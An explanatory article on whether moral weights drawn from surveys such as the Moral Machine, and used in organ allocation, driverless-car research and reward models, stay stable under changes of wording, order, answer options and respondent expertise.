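# How stable are the moral weights that surveys supply to AI systems?

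## How survey answers become numbers in an AI system

Some of the decisions that people now hand to computers are partly moral, such as which patient gets a scarce organ, who bears the risk when a driverless car loses its brakes, and whether a chatbot helps with a doubtful request. Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory that a programmer could write into the software, so researchers and developers often survey people instead. They ask a sample of people to make moral choices, fit a statistical model to the answers, and use the resulting numbers to train, steer or grade an AI system.

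Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out and recording people's moral judgments. They usually do this with pairwise comparisons, which ask respondents to choose between two options. The result is a moral weight, a number for how much a feature, such as age or the number of lives, counts in a moral choice. When many people respond, an aggregation rule is needed to combine their answers into one weight, ranking or policy. This process assumes that the judgments being measured are fairly stable. If the weight on age would have been different with another wording, a week later or in another country, then the AI system's behaviour depends partly on accidents of how, when and where the survey was run.

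### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty types such as a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor and a dog. Visitors must choose one of the two outcomes, with no option to treat them equally or to abstain. Researchers have since disputed how much this forced choice shaped the results.

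Each session has thirteen dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve cover six features of the characters, with two dilemmas for each feature: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and number. In these twelve, the software also randomises three circumstances: which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The six features and three circumstances are the study's nine factors, and the randomisation lets analysts separate their effects. For example, young characters are no more likely than old ones to be crossing on a green light, so the traffic light cannot explain the result if visitors spare the young more often.

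In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They summarised the effect of each feature by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability of being spared when that feature changes, averaged over all the others. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Exactly one side survives in a dilemma between young and old characters, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Since they also differ by 0.49, participants spared the young in 74.5% of such comparisons and the old in 25.5%.

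An AMCE of 0.49 would result if every visitor spared the young about three times in four, but also if about three in four visitors always spared the young and the rest never did. It also doesn't show how many old people the respondents would let die to save one child. And because it averages over the other features in the proportions in which the site mixed them, a site that showed more jaywalkers, for example, might have produced a different number from the same public.

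Besides the preference about age, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. The weakest were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car keep its course, and Awad and colleagues thought these too weak to matter much for policy.

The standard error on the age figure is 0.0008, which is tiny because the sample was enormous, but it measures only chance variation. The visitors selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to take the data as the final word on what societies want. Every scenario assumed that the car knew for certain who would die. The weights also differed between clusters of countries. The data cannot show whether a person who spared the child would do so again a few days later, because the site could generate about 26 million different dilemmas and hardly any visitor saw the same one twice.

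### From choices to weights

An AMCE describes what respondents did on average. A machine has to rank cases that nobody ever put to them, and for that it needs a score for every possible option. A common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability of choosing one of them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use it for choices between kidney patients. Each patient's score is a sum: the analyst multiplies the value of every feature by the weight of that feature and adds up the results. Then

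P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows.

In a hypothetical example with two features, each dependent child adds 0.5 to a patient's score, and each year of life gained from the transplant adds 0.1.

| | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
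|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0.5 each | 2, worth 1.0 | 0, worth 0 |
| Life-years gained | 0.1 each | 10, worth 1.0 | 15, worth 1.5 |
| Score | | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Patient A's score is 0.5 higher than the other patient's, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) is 0.62. If the weights are right, people choosing between these two patients should pick A 62% of the time. In practice, the analyst works backwards from the recorded choices, using a computer to search for the weights that would have made those choices most probable.

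The fitted weights are a set of trade-offs. Here one dependent counts for as much as five years of life. If a second survey with slightly different wording put the weight of a dependent at 0.25, both patients would score 1.5, and at any lower weight B would score higher. The same shift would not change the ranking of two patients whose scores were three points apart. Instability in a weight therefore changes decisions in close cases, and its overall importance depends on how many of those the system has to decide.

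Most systems built on such weights always give the kidney to the patient with the higher score, so the 62–38 split among respondents becomes 100–0 in the system's decisions. Someone has to choose this aggregation rule, because the survey answers don't determine it. A lottery weighted 62 to 38 would fit the same data just as well.

### Two systems built on fitted weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine data to build a system that chooses between options in a dilemma. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors. They fitted a separate list of weights for each visitor using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. They then averaged all the lists into one. When a dilemma arises, the system scores each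 option with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. A self-driving car would consult the system only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and no legal rule settled what to do.

The averaging happens in advance because a car whose brakes have failed has no time to run a million models. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their model the choice of rule mostly doesn't matter. The option with the highest averaged score wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

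On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures compare one set of fitted models with another. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. The individual models also rest on little data, since the researchers fitted 23 weights for each voter from about 14 answers. In a trial on artificial voters with only ten weights each, all of them known, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

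They reply that averaging cancels out much of the noise from hasty or ill-informed answers. That is a reasonable hope for careless clicks, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of anything that pushes most respondents the same way, and it provides no way to distinguish the two. They also point to a smaller project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes on donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff served as the voters. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

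A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney does not match. A kidney exchange pools such pairs and looks for swaps in which each donor gives to another pair's patient, either between two pairs or in a longer loop. An algorithm finds the best set of swaps, but often several sets save the same number of people. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used survey weights to choose among those sets in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

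The researchers began by asking 100 people recruited online which attributes a kidney policy morally ought or ought not to take into account. Age came first (80 for, 10 against), followed by behaviour that affects health and then general health. The researchers gave each of the three attributes two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight patient profiles, which form 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, in seven minutes on average, producing 8,092 comparisons.

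The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each profile. Their scores, p, are positive, and the probability of choosing A over B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). This is equivalent to the formula above, with p equal to e raised to the score used there. The young, healthy, light drinker got 1 and the same person with cancer in remission got 0.236, so under the model people would choose the healthy one 81% of the time. The old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer got 0.003.

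A Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably people pick one option over another, so the scores don't show that respondents thought the first patient four times as important as the second. Even if everyone preferred the healthy patient only slightly, everyone would choose that patient, and the ratio of the scores would grow without limit. Noothigattu and colleagues considered the use of such scores as measures of social benefit to be arguably the main limitation of the kidney study. Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt themselves, and they limited what the scores could do. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, regardless of patient profiles, and then uses the scores only to break ties. No respondent had compared two patients of one kind with three of another, so the researchers thought it wrong to let the weights decide such questions.

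In simulations of five years of daily matching, both the ordinary algorithm and the weighted one found a match for about 62% of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight profiles about equally. The weighted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one, and almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, which kept only the order of the profiles. The matches hardly changed. So even large errors in the sizes of the survey's scores matter little for this algorithm, as long as the ranking is right. They can matter more for the voting-based car, which adds weights together across features, so a change in the size of one weight can change its decision.

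### Research demonstrations and systems in use

Both are research demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept. Freedman and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation. They advise against using their weights in a real exchange, where doctors, patients and donors should have a say and age would need more than two values.

The United States decides who gets donor lungs using a score whose weights were informed by a survey. The score is a points system with no machine learning, but it also turns people's comparisons into weights and uses them to rank cases automatically. UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the work, explains its reasoning in *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*. Clinical data can show how urgent a case is, but not how much urgency should count against, say, the efficiency of getting the organ to the patient. To settle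 that, the designers surveyed the people affected using the analytic hierarchy process, in which respondents judge which of two attributes matters more and their answers are converted into percentage weights.

OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) shows how much the answers to a survey exercise depended on who gave them. Nearly 200 people took part in 2020, of whom 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, relatives or living donors. The existing score gave medical urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant. The committee responsible for the new policy did the exercise itself and gave urgency about three times the weight of survival. In the wider community, every group put at least 44% of the weight on survival, and several split the weight about evenly. One person at the meeting suspected that respondents were thinking of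 long-term survival, whereas the planned score would count only one year. If so, part of the gap came from how people understood the question.

The committee had analysts test candidate sets of weights in a simulation of the national waiting list, rather than simply adopting anyone's answers. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation. Under the old rules, 435 simulated candidates died waiting. With urgency and survival weighted equally, 260 died when placement efficiency (how far and how easily the lungs travel) made up 10% of the score, 269 at 15% and 280 at 20%. The policy that began in 2023 gave urgency and survival 25% each and efficiency 10%.

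In November 2025 the network's board voted to change those weights, after a rise in the number of lungs going to candidates out of turn. According to *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the system, the new score gives efficiency a weight of 15% and reduces every other weight in proportion. The change took effect in May 2026, although the medical experts on the lung committee unanimously opposed it, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. The decision did not come from a new survey. Once a weight is in use, the people who run the system can change it even if public opinion stays the same.

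The most common use of human judgments in AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is less visible. It trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and chatbot developers have used it widely. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to any answer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The link between scores and choices is typically the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the network's output in place of a weighted sum. Nobody asks the raters how much age or honesty should count, but their moral views still affect their choices when the two answers differ in how far they help with a risky request or how bluntly they tell an unwelcome truth. An analyst can look up the weight on dependents in a kidney model and question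 it, but in a reward model the corresponding quantities are spread over a vast number of parameters, which makes an unstable judgment much harder to find.

### What it means for a weight to be stable

People who call a moral weight stable can mean several different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What varies | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or answer options | The facts of the case | "Save A" becomes "let B die", or the survey adds a button for "no preference" |
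| Order | The set of questions | The kidney question comes after a question about drunk driving instead of before it |
| Occasion | The person and the question | The same respondent judges the same two patients again next week |
| Population | The question | Patients answer in place of surgeons, or Japan in place of France |
| Period | The question and the country | A survey from the 1990s and its repetition today |

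A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same facts in different words, and an order effect is a change caused by the sequence of the questions. Survey designers can guard against some of these effects. For example, Freedman and colleagues reversed the two patients' positions on the screen for half of their respondents, so that a habit of picking the upper patient would cancel out.

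The kind of stability that AI researchers most often take for granted is that people will give the same answers on different occasions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that psychologists expect a questionnaire to come with a measure of how well people's answers agree when they take it twice, while most surveys for AI ask each person once. The paper gives the example of a doctor who favours equal shares for all hospitals one day and treating the greatest number of patients the next, although nothing relevant has changed. An observer could not say which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor has a preference at all.

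An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. If ten respondents in a hundred switch from A to B between two sessions and another ten switch from B to A, a fifth of the respondents have changed their answers but the average has not moved. An aggregate weight for a national policy may still be usable despite such changes, but a model of one particular doctor will not be.

When an answer changes, the reason matters more than the change itself. Some changes are random errors, which happen because the respondent was tired, misread a number, or found the two patients so evenly matched that they picked one at random. These errors pull choices towards an even split. If half of all answers in the kidney example were random, patient A's 62% would drop to 56%, and the fitted weights would shrink. But A would still lead, and a larger sample would give more confidence in that lead.

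A larger sample does not reduce systematic bias. If the wording makes dependents more vivid than life-years, it shifts most answers in the same direction, and asking ten million more people only gives a more precise estimate of the biased average. The Moral Machine's tiny standard error alone therefore doesn't show that its results are unbiased.

People sometimes change their minds for a reason. A respondent who has been ranking heavy drinkers lower may stop after learning about addiction or thinking longer. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes like this and ignore arbitrary ones. But both appear in the data as the same switch from one answer to another. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as the respondent's stated reasons, the time taken to answer, or an experiment that varies one suspected cause at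 a time.

A stable weight is not necessarily a correct one. Some researchers grade a machine's ethics by comparing its decisions with the Moral Machine results, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that this uses the survey data as a proxy for moral facts. But a population can hold the same prejudice for a century. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, and age is one of the strongest preferences that Awad and colleagues found. If the survey returned 0.49 every year for a decade, that would show how firmly the public disagrees with the commission, but not which of them is right. Instability can be more informative, because when two wordings describe the same facts but produce different weights, at least one of the weights must be wrong. The answers alone give no way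 to choose between them.

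## Experiments that change the wording, the answer options or the order

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much that restriction mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain what driverless cars should do when somebody has to die. Each question dealt with a single feature. Roughly half the participants, picked at random, had two possible answers, for example to kill men and save women or to kill women and save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of people given two answers chose to save women, while 97.9% of those given three chose equal treatment.

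Participants were randomly assigned to see the third answer or not, so that answer caused the difference between the groups. The forced-choice group also reproduced the overall pattern of the Moral Machine results, so the smaller sample or the simpler questions are unlikely to explain the gap. Equal treatment was the most common answer for seven of the eight features in the survey, including age, where about 80% chose it. For the eighth, the number of lives, the most common answer was still to save the larger group.

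A change like this can almost erase a moral weight. Suppose a car that treats men and women equally hits either group with the same probability. Then even if the remaining 2.1% of respondents all wanted to save women, women would survive in 51% of such accidents, about 2 points more often than men. In the forced-choice group, the gap was 75 points. An analyst could instead drop the "equal" answers as ties and fit the weight to the rest, but the weight would then reflect the opinions of about 26 people out of 1,223.

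The 87.7% figure is itself odd, because gender was one of the weaker preferences on the Moral Machine site. Respondents there weighed gender against other features of the same accident. When a question mentions only gender, even a slight preference for women decides the answer.

Bigman and Gray ran two more studies. People might have picked the third answer only because it alone didn't mention killing, so in the second study 843 Americans saw a harsher version, in which the car decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. Perhaps people don't see jaywalking as a "personal feature" in the way they see age or sex.

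In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on the structure of the accident, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on features like people's age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car. But the second car combined all these features, so anyone who would accept a preference for children but not one for the rich had to reject it entirely.

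### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the method of measurement can affect the result, but deny that theirs made it impossible to express a preference for equality. Every Moral Machine dilemma varied at least two things, so a visitor who thought that age shouldn't count could have ignored it and decided on another basis. If millions had done so, age would have ranked at the bottom. This is statistically correct, but doing so would be demanding for somebody clicking through thirteen dilemmas. The team also concedes that visitors had no way to state a preference for equality directly.

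Their main criticism is that the first two answers in Bigman and Gray's survey contain the word "kill" and the third does not, which makes the third more attractive at a glance. They argue that the third option could just as accurately be described as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. They also point out that the harsher wording in the second study had already cut the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

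So the survey that revealed one effect of the answer options was itself subject to another. There may be no neutral wording, since "indiscriminately" is at least as loaded as "equally". The less appealing wording reduced support for equality, but equality still received more than four-fifths of the answers for gender, fitness and status. The wording changed the outcome only for law-breaking, where opinion was more evenly divided.

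Awad and colleagues also analysed unpublished data from 585,531 users of a page that visitors could open after the thirteen dilemmas. It had nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant treating them the same. The strong preferences from the dilemmas held up for four factors: saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers. The most common setting for each of these was away from the midpoint. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, the dilemmas had shown weak preferences and the most common slider setting was equal treatment. The two methods clearly disagreed only about social status, where visitors had tended to spare higher-status characters in the dilemmas but asked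 for equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemma choices may reveal an implicit bias that the same people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

However, the software started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. Somebody who had spared the children would find the age slider already pushed towards the baby because of their choices in about two dilemmas designed to test age. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but about two-thirds left the least-moved slider where the software had put it.

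The team therefore repeated the analysis with only the sliders that people had moved, and describes this as a stronger test, but the problem remains. Users who drag the slider away from the baby may stop short of the middle, and users who were content with a slider already at the midpoint are left out. Both effects would make equality look less popular than it was. The agreement between sliders and dilemmas is therefore weaker evidence than the huge sample suggests. The disagreement over status is fairly strong evidence, because people moved those sliders away from where the software had placed them.

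The two teams are closer than they sound in their exchange. Equality is the most common answer on gender, fitness and status, both in Bigman and Gray's survey and on the sliders. Respondents also prefer to save more lives under both methods. The main disagreement is over age, where the sliders' starting points probably mattered a good deal because the dilemmas had shown such a strong preference for the young.

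One of Bigman and Gray's arguments doesn't depend on these percentages. If the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. A forced choice measures what people would do if they had to discriminate. Manufacturers don't have to, because a car can ignore age and sex or not detect them, so a survey meant to guide manufacturers should at least offer the option of ignoring those traits.

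### The same trade-off in a different task

Researchers can also keep the options the same and change what they ask people to do with them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies that gave 719 participants pairs of dilemmas. In one version of each dilemma, somebody kills a person directly and violently to save many others. In the other, somebody kills a person indirectly, through some mechanism, and saves only a few.

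Some participants chose which of two acts was more morally right. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the two acts equally right. Suppose the indirect killing saves 5 people, and a participant writes that the direct killing would have to save 40 to be equally right. That participant implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one. Anyone with a settled view of how lives trade off against violence should favor the same act in both tasks.

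*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), a conference poster by the same team, reports that participants favoured the direct killing that saved 100 in an average of 60% of the pairs when they chose and 92% when they matched. When they rated each act on a scale instead, the figure was 53%, against 93% for matching. Each task had different participants, and each experiment had fewer than 100. But the team also brought the same 134 students into the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart, and they favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86% when matching. Random changes of mind over two weeks would go in both directions, so they could hardly produce such a large shift in one direction.

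The majority favoured saving 100 people in every task, so "reversal" describes the individual answers better than the majority view. The ranking therefore stays the same, but the size of the weights changes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.4 in score and 92% to a lead of 2.4, so the saved lives would seem to count for far more in one survey than in the other.

Showing the acts together or apart also changed the ratings. Among people who saw only one kind of killing, the direct killings got an average rightness rating of 0.13 and the indirect ones 1.32. People who saw both on the same page gave them 0.59 and 0.50. Although the order reversed, the second pair of ratings is practically a tie, so the main change is that direct killing lost its clear disadvantage. People may need to see a 5 beside a number like 100 to judge its size, whereas they can judge violence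 without a comparison. Developers who collect harm ratings for training data must also decide whether to show raters chatbot answers singly or in pairs.

One objection to the matching results is that the task may push some people into a trade-off they reject, much as the Moral Machine pushed its visitors into choosing between men and women. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify a brutal killing cannot honestly answer a question that asks for a number, except perhaps with an absurdly large one.

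The objection is weaker for medical questions, where hardly anyone thinks that one good should never be traded for another. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked which of two programmes for cancer patients it would be more ethical to fund. One kept more patients alive, and the other spared them a painful symptom. In the first experiment, participants favoured survival in 60% of the pairs when they chose or rated and in 85% when they matched, and the gap appeared for all nine symptoms tested. It also appeared when the same people did both tasks at least 13 days apart.

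Two exclusions limit how far the exact numbers from the first experiment generalise. The researchers excluded 102 of the 251 participants for failing a comprehension check, along with every answer that rated the two programmes as equally ethical. Participants could easily express indifference when rating but could not do so when choosing, so the percentages cover only cases where people had a preference or were forced to state one.

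Consumer researchers have known of similar reversals for decades. The usual explanation is that people who are choosing tend to pick whichever option is better on the feature that seems most important, while people who are matching have to work with the numbers. Landy and colleagues take their findings as support for the view that at least some moral judgments are constructed preferences, which people form while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. Awad and colleagues allow for the same possibility, suggesting that their method and Bigman and Gray's may draw out different parts of preferences that have not yet solidified. If that is right, a more careful survey would not uncover the true weight, because people had none before they were asked.

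Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, found that the reversals do not depend on the phrase "morally right". They asked 115 people how strongly they believed that an act was forbidden, permissible or required, and the answers again depended on the task. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports a different inconsistency in ethical decisions, the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is plainly worse than an existing one makes people more likely to choose the existing one. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this because it uses only the scores of the two options being compared.

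### Trolley problems in a different order

In the Switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In the Push version, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people find pushing much worse, but how much worse depends on which case they see first.

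Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was Push for half the participants and Drop for the other half. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

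| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Size of the change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average rating for Switch moved by a full point, from the good side of neutral to the bad side, while the average for Push hardly changed.

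The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

Order affects the two cases in a pair so differently because people hold one judgment more firmly than the other. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker notices that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and rates it as less acceptable to be consistent. There is less pressure in the opposite direction, since someone who has approved of flipping the switch still finds the push repugnant and says so, even though this means treating the two cases differently. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that, in general, order affects only judgments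 of acts that people normally accept, and only when a case that they normally reject comes immediately before.

Their own experiment presented five trolley cases, either from most to least acceptable or in reverse. With the most acceptable case first, 32% of participants said it was wrong to turn the trolley in Switch. With the least acceptable first, 68% did. For pushing the man off the footbridge, the figures were 76% and 80%. Each group had only 25 people, so the percentages are rough, but the order made a much larger difference in Switch than in the footbridge case.

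Later work by Wiegmann and a colleague suggests that an earlier case draws attention to part of the causal structure of the next one. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* draw the awkward conclusion that such an effect could be a kind of learning. Philosophers do much the same thing on purpose when they compare two cases to find out what separates them. But if people learn from the comparison, they should reach the same judgments whichever case they saw first. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people had seen both cases when they gave the second rating, and the order still affected how many of them treated the two alike. Perhaps some would have changed their first rating if the survey had let them go back.

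### Lives saved and lives lost

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested a well-known framing effect. In their version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 600 people will die under Programme A. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, used the same design with different numbers.

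When the first problem participants saw described people being saved, 32% of the philosophers and 43% of the other academics chose the gamble. When it described people dying, 79% and 83% did, although the outcomes were identical. Participants then saw the other disaster in the opposite wording, and their answers were closer to an even split, which suggests that the first problem was still influencing them.

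A few researchers doubt that the two wordings describe the same facts. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will die. On that reading, it makes sense to choose the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the second problem used the same wording as the first, so readers who understood it this way should have shown the same pattern again. They would also have expected experts, who know how these problems work, to read the numbers as exact. The reply is persuasive for this experiment but doesn't settle the question for others. Anyone who calls two wordings equivalent has to check that respondents read them that way.

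### The expertise defence

When psychologists began to report such results, many philosophers replied that the participants were amateurs, an objection that became known as the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, explains that almost all of the experiments until the early 2010s had used people without philosophical training, and that these philosophers saw no reason to assume that the results held for professionals. Whether professionals are also affected is relevant to AI because a developer who distrusts the public's answers might turn to a panel of ethicists.

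In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups saw moral cases. The cases were trolley problems, contrasts between harmful actions and harmful omissions, and cases in which luck decides whether the same reckless act hurts anyone. Philosophers were about as sensitive to order as the other two groups.

Most of the philosophers in the 2015 experiment (77%) already knew the trolley problem and the principle that philosophers use it to discuss, the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to kill someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. A random half of all participants got instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case, and then had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, against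 49 seconds for everyone else. Reflection made them less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% against 54%), but it did not make their answers any less dependent on order or wording.

Nothing else the researchers tried reduced the effect of order either. Philosophers who reported expertise on these very problems, or a stable opinion before the experiment, shifted at least as much as their colleagues. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it does not show that ethicists are more swayed by order than other philosophers. The comparison between all philosophers and all non-philosophers is much more reliable,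 because the samples were large enough to detect even a small advantage.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised by this and are still inclined to think that enough expertise must offer some protection. Later research gives them some support. According to *Framing Effects*, Wiegmann and Horvath found in 2020 that expert ethicists were susceptible to framing in the disease problem but perhaps less susceptible than laypeople to four other framing effects. They concluded that the experts have "a genuine advantage" with some well-known biases. Expertise may therefore help with certain questions, but it evidently doesn't protect against framing effects in general, and a developer who consulted ethicists would still have to vary the order and wording to find out which questions it helps with.

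Experts may also be biased in a different direction from laypeople. In a study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, participants judged whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one prisoner to save the others. Among laypeople, 19% said yes when the text addressed the reader as "you", and 53% when it was about a man called Jim. Among philosophers, 36% said yes for "you" and 9% for Jim. Averaging the two groups would have hidden most of the wording's effect in both.

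Asking about principles instead of cases may not avoid order effects. In a 2012 experiment, the order of the preceding cases changed the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect from 62% to 46%. This finding did not replicate in 2015, when the shares were 59% and 62%, no real difference. But in the 2015 experiment, philosophers who had read about the push were less likely than those who had read about the trapdoor to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than doing it at a distance (22% against 32%). Principles may be steadier than verdicts on particular cases, but they still seem to depend partly on which cases people have just been thinking about.

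### How large the effects are

Most experiments show different wordings to different people, so they measure how the totals change but not how many people would have changed their answer. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimates that number from the change in the totals. If 88% of one group and 66% of the other agree with a statement, the estimate is that about 22% of people would have answered differently in the other group and 78% would have answered the same. Across the published experiments that had found a significant effect, Demaree-Cotton estimates that an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. That average would be higher if it included the experiments that found no significant effect.

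Demaree-Cotton is arguing against the claim that moral intuitions are too unreliable to trust without further support, and thinks 80% is good enough for a start. But the estimate assumes that all the switching goes in one direction. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so at least 20% would have changed their answers. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) criticise the calculation on similar grounds in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, and add that it left out many published studies.

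Several features of a survey, including its wording, order and answer options, could also influence people at once. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this and notes that nobody had measured how such effects combine. If each of three features had a 20% chance of changing an answer, independently of the others, about half of all answers would depend on at least one of them. We don't know whether the chances are independent, so this example only illustrates how quickly modest effects could add up.

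McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. In the experiments that showed the two wordings to different people, the average effect was d = 0.50. On a question that would otherwise divide people evenly, that corresponds to about 61% support with one wording and 39% with the other.

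The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small experiments with weak results were missing from the literature, and a suspicious number of findings were right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues used a standard procedure to fill in the 93 results that seemed to be missing, which lowered the average to d = 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. The correction is a guess about experiments that nobody has seen, so the true average could be some way from both the published and the corrected figures, though it is unlikely to be zero.

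The experiments varied far more than chance would explain, so a survey designer cannot predict the effect of a particular question from the average. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease and meltdown problems produced a gap of 47 points among philosophers, or a d of about 1.1, which is more than twice even the uncorrected pooled figure. McDonald and colleagues tested factors that might make the effect larger or smaller, and most made no significant difference. The effect was about equally strong online and in the laboratory, among students and other people, and in questions that involved deaths and those that did not. The original disease problem gave a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than all the other scenarios together (0.46).

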